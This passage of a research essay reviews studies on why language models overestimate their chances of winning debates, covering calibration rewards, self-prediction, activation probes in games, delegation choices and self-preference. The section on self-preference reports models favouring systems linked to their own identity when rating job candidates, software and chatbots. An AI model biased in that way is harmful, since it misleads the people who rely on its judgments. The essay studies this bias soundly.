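The penalty may not be enough if a model rarely states low numbers to begin with. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that three small models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. A calibration reward narrowed the average gap between confidence and accuracy but did not make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although Damani and colleagues' penalty improved both. If a model debating a copy of itself rarely went below 50%, it could average 50% only by saying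 50% almost every time, because it would have too few low forecasts to balance high ones.

### Little knowledge of their own abilities

A model may forecast badly because it knows little about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how models behaved in nine tests and asked the models to predict the results. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user disagreed. A model's predictions correlated highly with the results if it predicted higher rates for the subjects in which it gave way more often.

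| Information given | Who answered, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's results in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's results in other situations | An outside analyst, about the model | 0.28 |
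| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |

The outside analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been better at reading such records than some of the models it was compared with. To check, Blandfort and Pawar had six smaller models read one another's records as well as their own. The correlation was 0.24 when a model predicted itself and 0.25 when it predicted another, so models gained no advantage from reading their own records. Larger models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did not describe themselves detectably better than the small ones.

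One of the nine tests, the closest to forecasting success, measured accuracy on exam questions. Given only a description, models underestimated their own accuracy by 8 points and that of AI agents in general by 15. When they saw the questions, they overestimated their own accuracy by 7 points and that of AI agents in general by 5. They therefore forecast higher accuracy for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 7 points in the first case and 2 in the second, but they still underestimated themselves when given only a description. Blandfort and Pawar added the analysis after seeing the results.

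Poor self-knowledge could explain why models can't tell which contests they will win. But a model debating a copy of itself has an even chance of winning however well it debates, so poor self-knowledge doesn't explain high forecasts in those debates. The model might be applying a general idea of AI assistants as capable to itself, without accounting for its opponent being just as capable.

Against other opponents, self-knowledge would be more useful. Researchers could show part of a model's Game Arena record to both that model and another one, and ask each to forecast the first model's remaining games. If the first model forecast its own games better than the second did, but had no such advantage with other players' games, it would have some knowledge of itself that didn't come from the record.

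### Information missing from the stated answer

A network may also contain useful information that its stated answers leave out. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for such information in three models with downloadable weights: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

They used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A simple probe for a yes-or-no fact multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

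*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*)))

The *h* values are the activations, the *w* values are the weights, and *b* is a constant. The researchers recorded the activations just before the model chose its move, in games where they knew the hidden facts. They fitted the weights on some of those games and tested the probe on others, without changing the model. They also asked the model directly for the same facts.

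| Game | Hidden fact | More accurate source |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated two-choice game | How often the opponent picks each option | Probe |
| Repeated two-choice game | The equilibrium strategies | Probe |
| Simplified three-player poker | An opponent's card | Probe |
| The Chameleon | Which player doesn't know the secret word | Probe |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Stated answer |

The method may explain the exception. For the secret word, Sobotka and colleagues couldn't use an ordinary trained probe, so they compared the activations with the network's internal representation of each possible word.

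A probe might also compute the hidden fact itself, even if the network hadn't. To check this, the researchers trained an equally simple classifier on the raw information in the prompt. It was almost as accurate as the probe on the opponent's habits but stayed near chance on the equilibrium strategies. The network must therefore have done part of the equilibrium computation before the probe read its activations.

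The models also used this information poorly. In the two-choice games, choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Their estimates became less responsive to new evidence as play went on. In poker and The Chameleon, the correlation between changes in the probe's estimates and the changes the evidence justified fell to less than half its initial value by the third turn. A debater that responded too weakly to its opponent's arguments would keep its forecast too close to its starting value, but this alone wouldn't make the forecast rise.

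These results all concern hidden facts rather than chances of winning. A similar probe trained on game results could test whether a model's activations help predict wins that its stated forecasts miss. If the model won half its games, fitting the probe would bring its average forecast close to half, even if nothing in the network represented an unbiased forecast. That average would therefore not show that the model "really" expected to win only half its games. A fair comparison would also correct the stated forecasts for their average error, then test whether they or the probe's forecasts better separated wins from losses.

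The wording of the question can also change how informative the answer is. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models attempt 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, ability, effort and other qualities from 1 to 10. Effort ratings often predicted failure better than confidence ratings did, and they gave less optimistic estimates when the researchers treated low effort as a high chance of success. But effort ratings aren't probabilities, so how optimistic they look depends partly on that conversion. They could also mislead in a contest, because a game that takes a model little effort may be just as easy for its opponent.

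### Answering or delegating to a teammate

If models only had trouble putting their chances into numbers, they might do better when they didn't have to give a number. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, gave models a choice between answering a hard question and delegating it to a teammate. The goal was for the team to get as many right answers as possible. Each model first saw how the teammate had done on earlier questions, so it could compare the teammate's chances with its own.

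A model with a useful sense of its own confidence should keep the questions it can answer and hand over the rest. Ackerman tested this by correlating whether a model had answered a question correctly in an earlier test with whether it chose to answer that question in the game, after accounting for visible clues such as topic and length. The highest correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3. Newer models generally did better.

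This is a demanding measure, because a model may be equally confident in right and wrong answers. For models whose answer probabilities were available, Ackerman also checked whether they delegated more when those probabilities were more evenly spread. The correlation was nearly 0.5 for the best model. An internal signal of uncertainty does seem to affect these choices, but the models use it only partly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team beat both its own score and its teammate's, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two of the question sets.

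Nearly all models delegated more to a better teammate, but some delegated too little even to one with a perfect record. OpenAI's models answered too many questions themselves in all but one of Ackerman's comparisons. This looks like overconfidence shown through a choice rather than a stated number, although training a chatbot to answer whatever a user asks could produce the same behavior.

A similar choice could test a model's optimism without asking for a forecast. Researchers could offer the model either a prize for beating its own copy or a lottery ticket with a 60% chance of the same prize. If the game has no draws, the lottery is better, because the model has an even chance against its copy. A model that kept choosing to play would either be overrating its chances or prefer playing. Repeating the choice with another player taking the model's place in the game would help distinguish the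 two.

### Favouring themselves

Models may also rate themselves highly because they associate themselves with good things. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match positive and negative words with their own name or a competitor's. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini 98.4% of the time. The preference disappeared when the researchers used OpenAI's interface for programmers, where the model had not been told which system it was.

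This let the researchers assign an identity in the prompt. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 94.3% of its choices when the prompt called it ChatGPT, but in only 0.2% when the prompt called it Gemini. Its preference followed the assigned identity rather than the true one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less, from favouring Gemini over GPT 98.9% of the time to 55.6%. Models also favoured an invented system called Kingo when the prompt gave them that name.

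Lehr and colleagues argue that this isn't just role-play, because telling the models to be neutral and unbiased made little difference. That supports their argument but doesn't prove it, since a model could follow the identity instruction more closely than the request for neutrality. The effect also appeared in ratings of job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. By the researchers' measure, models favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6% of the time, though the ratings often differed by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

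None of these experiments asked for a forecast, so they are only indirect evidence about win forecasts. A preference for their own names could help explain why debaters' opening bets were higher against different models than against copies of themselves, but the prompt for debates with copies also said the opponent was equally capable, which could explain the difference too. The preference can't easily explain high bets against a copy, which would have the same name.

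A more general preference for "me" over others could still apply there. Lehr and colleagues found this preference in both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash without assigning either model an identity. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was also the only debater whose opening bets against a copy of itself averaged below 50%, so a strong association between "me" and good words evidently doesn't guarantee high win forecasts.

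Researchers could test for an effect of identity by giving two copies of a model invented names and describing both systems as equally strong. Each copy would forecast the same game twice, once under each name. Real names would make a worse test, because a model told that it is a stronger system may have a good reason to raise its forecast.

### Speaking as an advocate

A model may bet high partly because it is still arguing for its side, as it was instructed to do in the debate prompts. If so, the same model should give that side a lower chance of winning when it is only a spectator.

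This comparison works only if the spectator sees the same information as the debater. At the opening bet, the debater has seen only its own side's speech, and a spectator that read both speeches might be less confident for that reason alone. Researchers should therefore show one fresh copy of the model only the Proposition's speech and another only the Opposition's, and ask each how likely that side is to win. The correct average across the two sides is again 50%.

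If the spectators averaged about 64%, as the debaters did, reading a one-sided case would be enough to produce the error. If they averaged 50%, all 14 points of the error would come from taking part. If they averaged 58%, 8 points would come from the one-sided case and 6 from taking part.

Taking part includes both having a side and writing a speech for it. To separate their effects, researchers could assign a side to another fresh copy, show it a speech that a different copy had written, and ask for a forecast before it wrote anything. If its forecast matched the spectator's, having a side would not be enough on its own to raise the forecast.

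Even then, a high forecast could be a performance, or the model may have persuaded itself, as human debaters did in the study by Schwardmann and colleagues. Researchers could tell the debater after its speech that the debate was over and that only the accuracy of its forecast now mattered. If the forecast immediately fell to the spectator's level, that would suggest the debater had been speaking in its role. If the forecast stayed high, the speech might still be influencing it, because the text would remain in the conversation.

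Repeating the comparison at the closing bet would test why confidence grows. The spectator would need to read the same five speeches as the debater. If the spectators' average confidence stayed level while the debaters' rose by 11 points, the rise would come from arguing rather than from reading the speeches.
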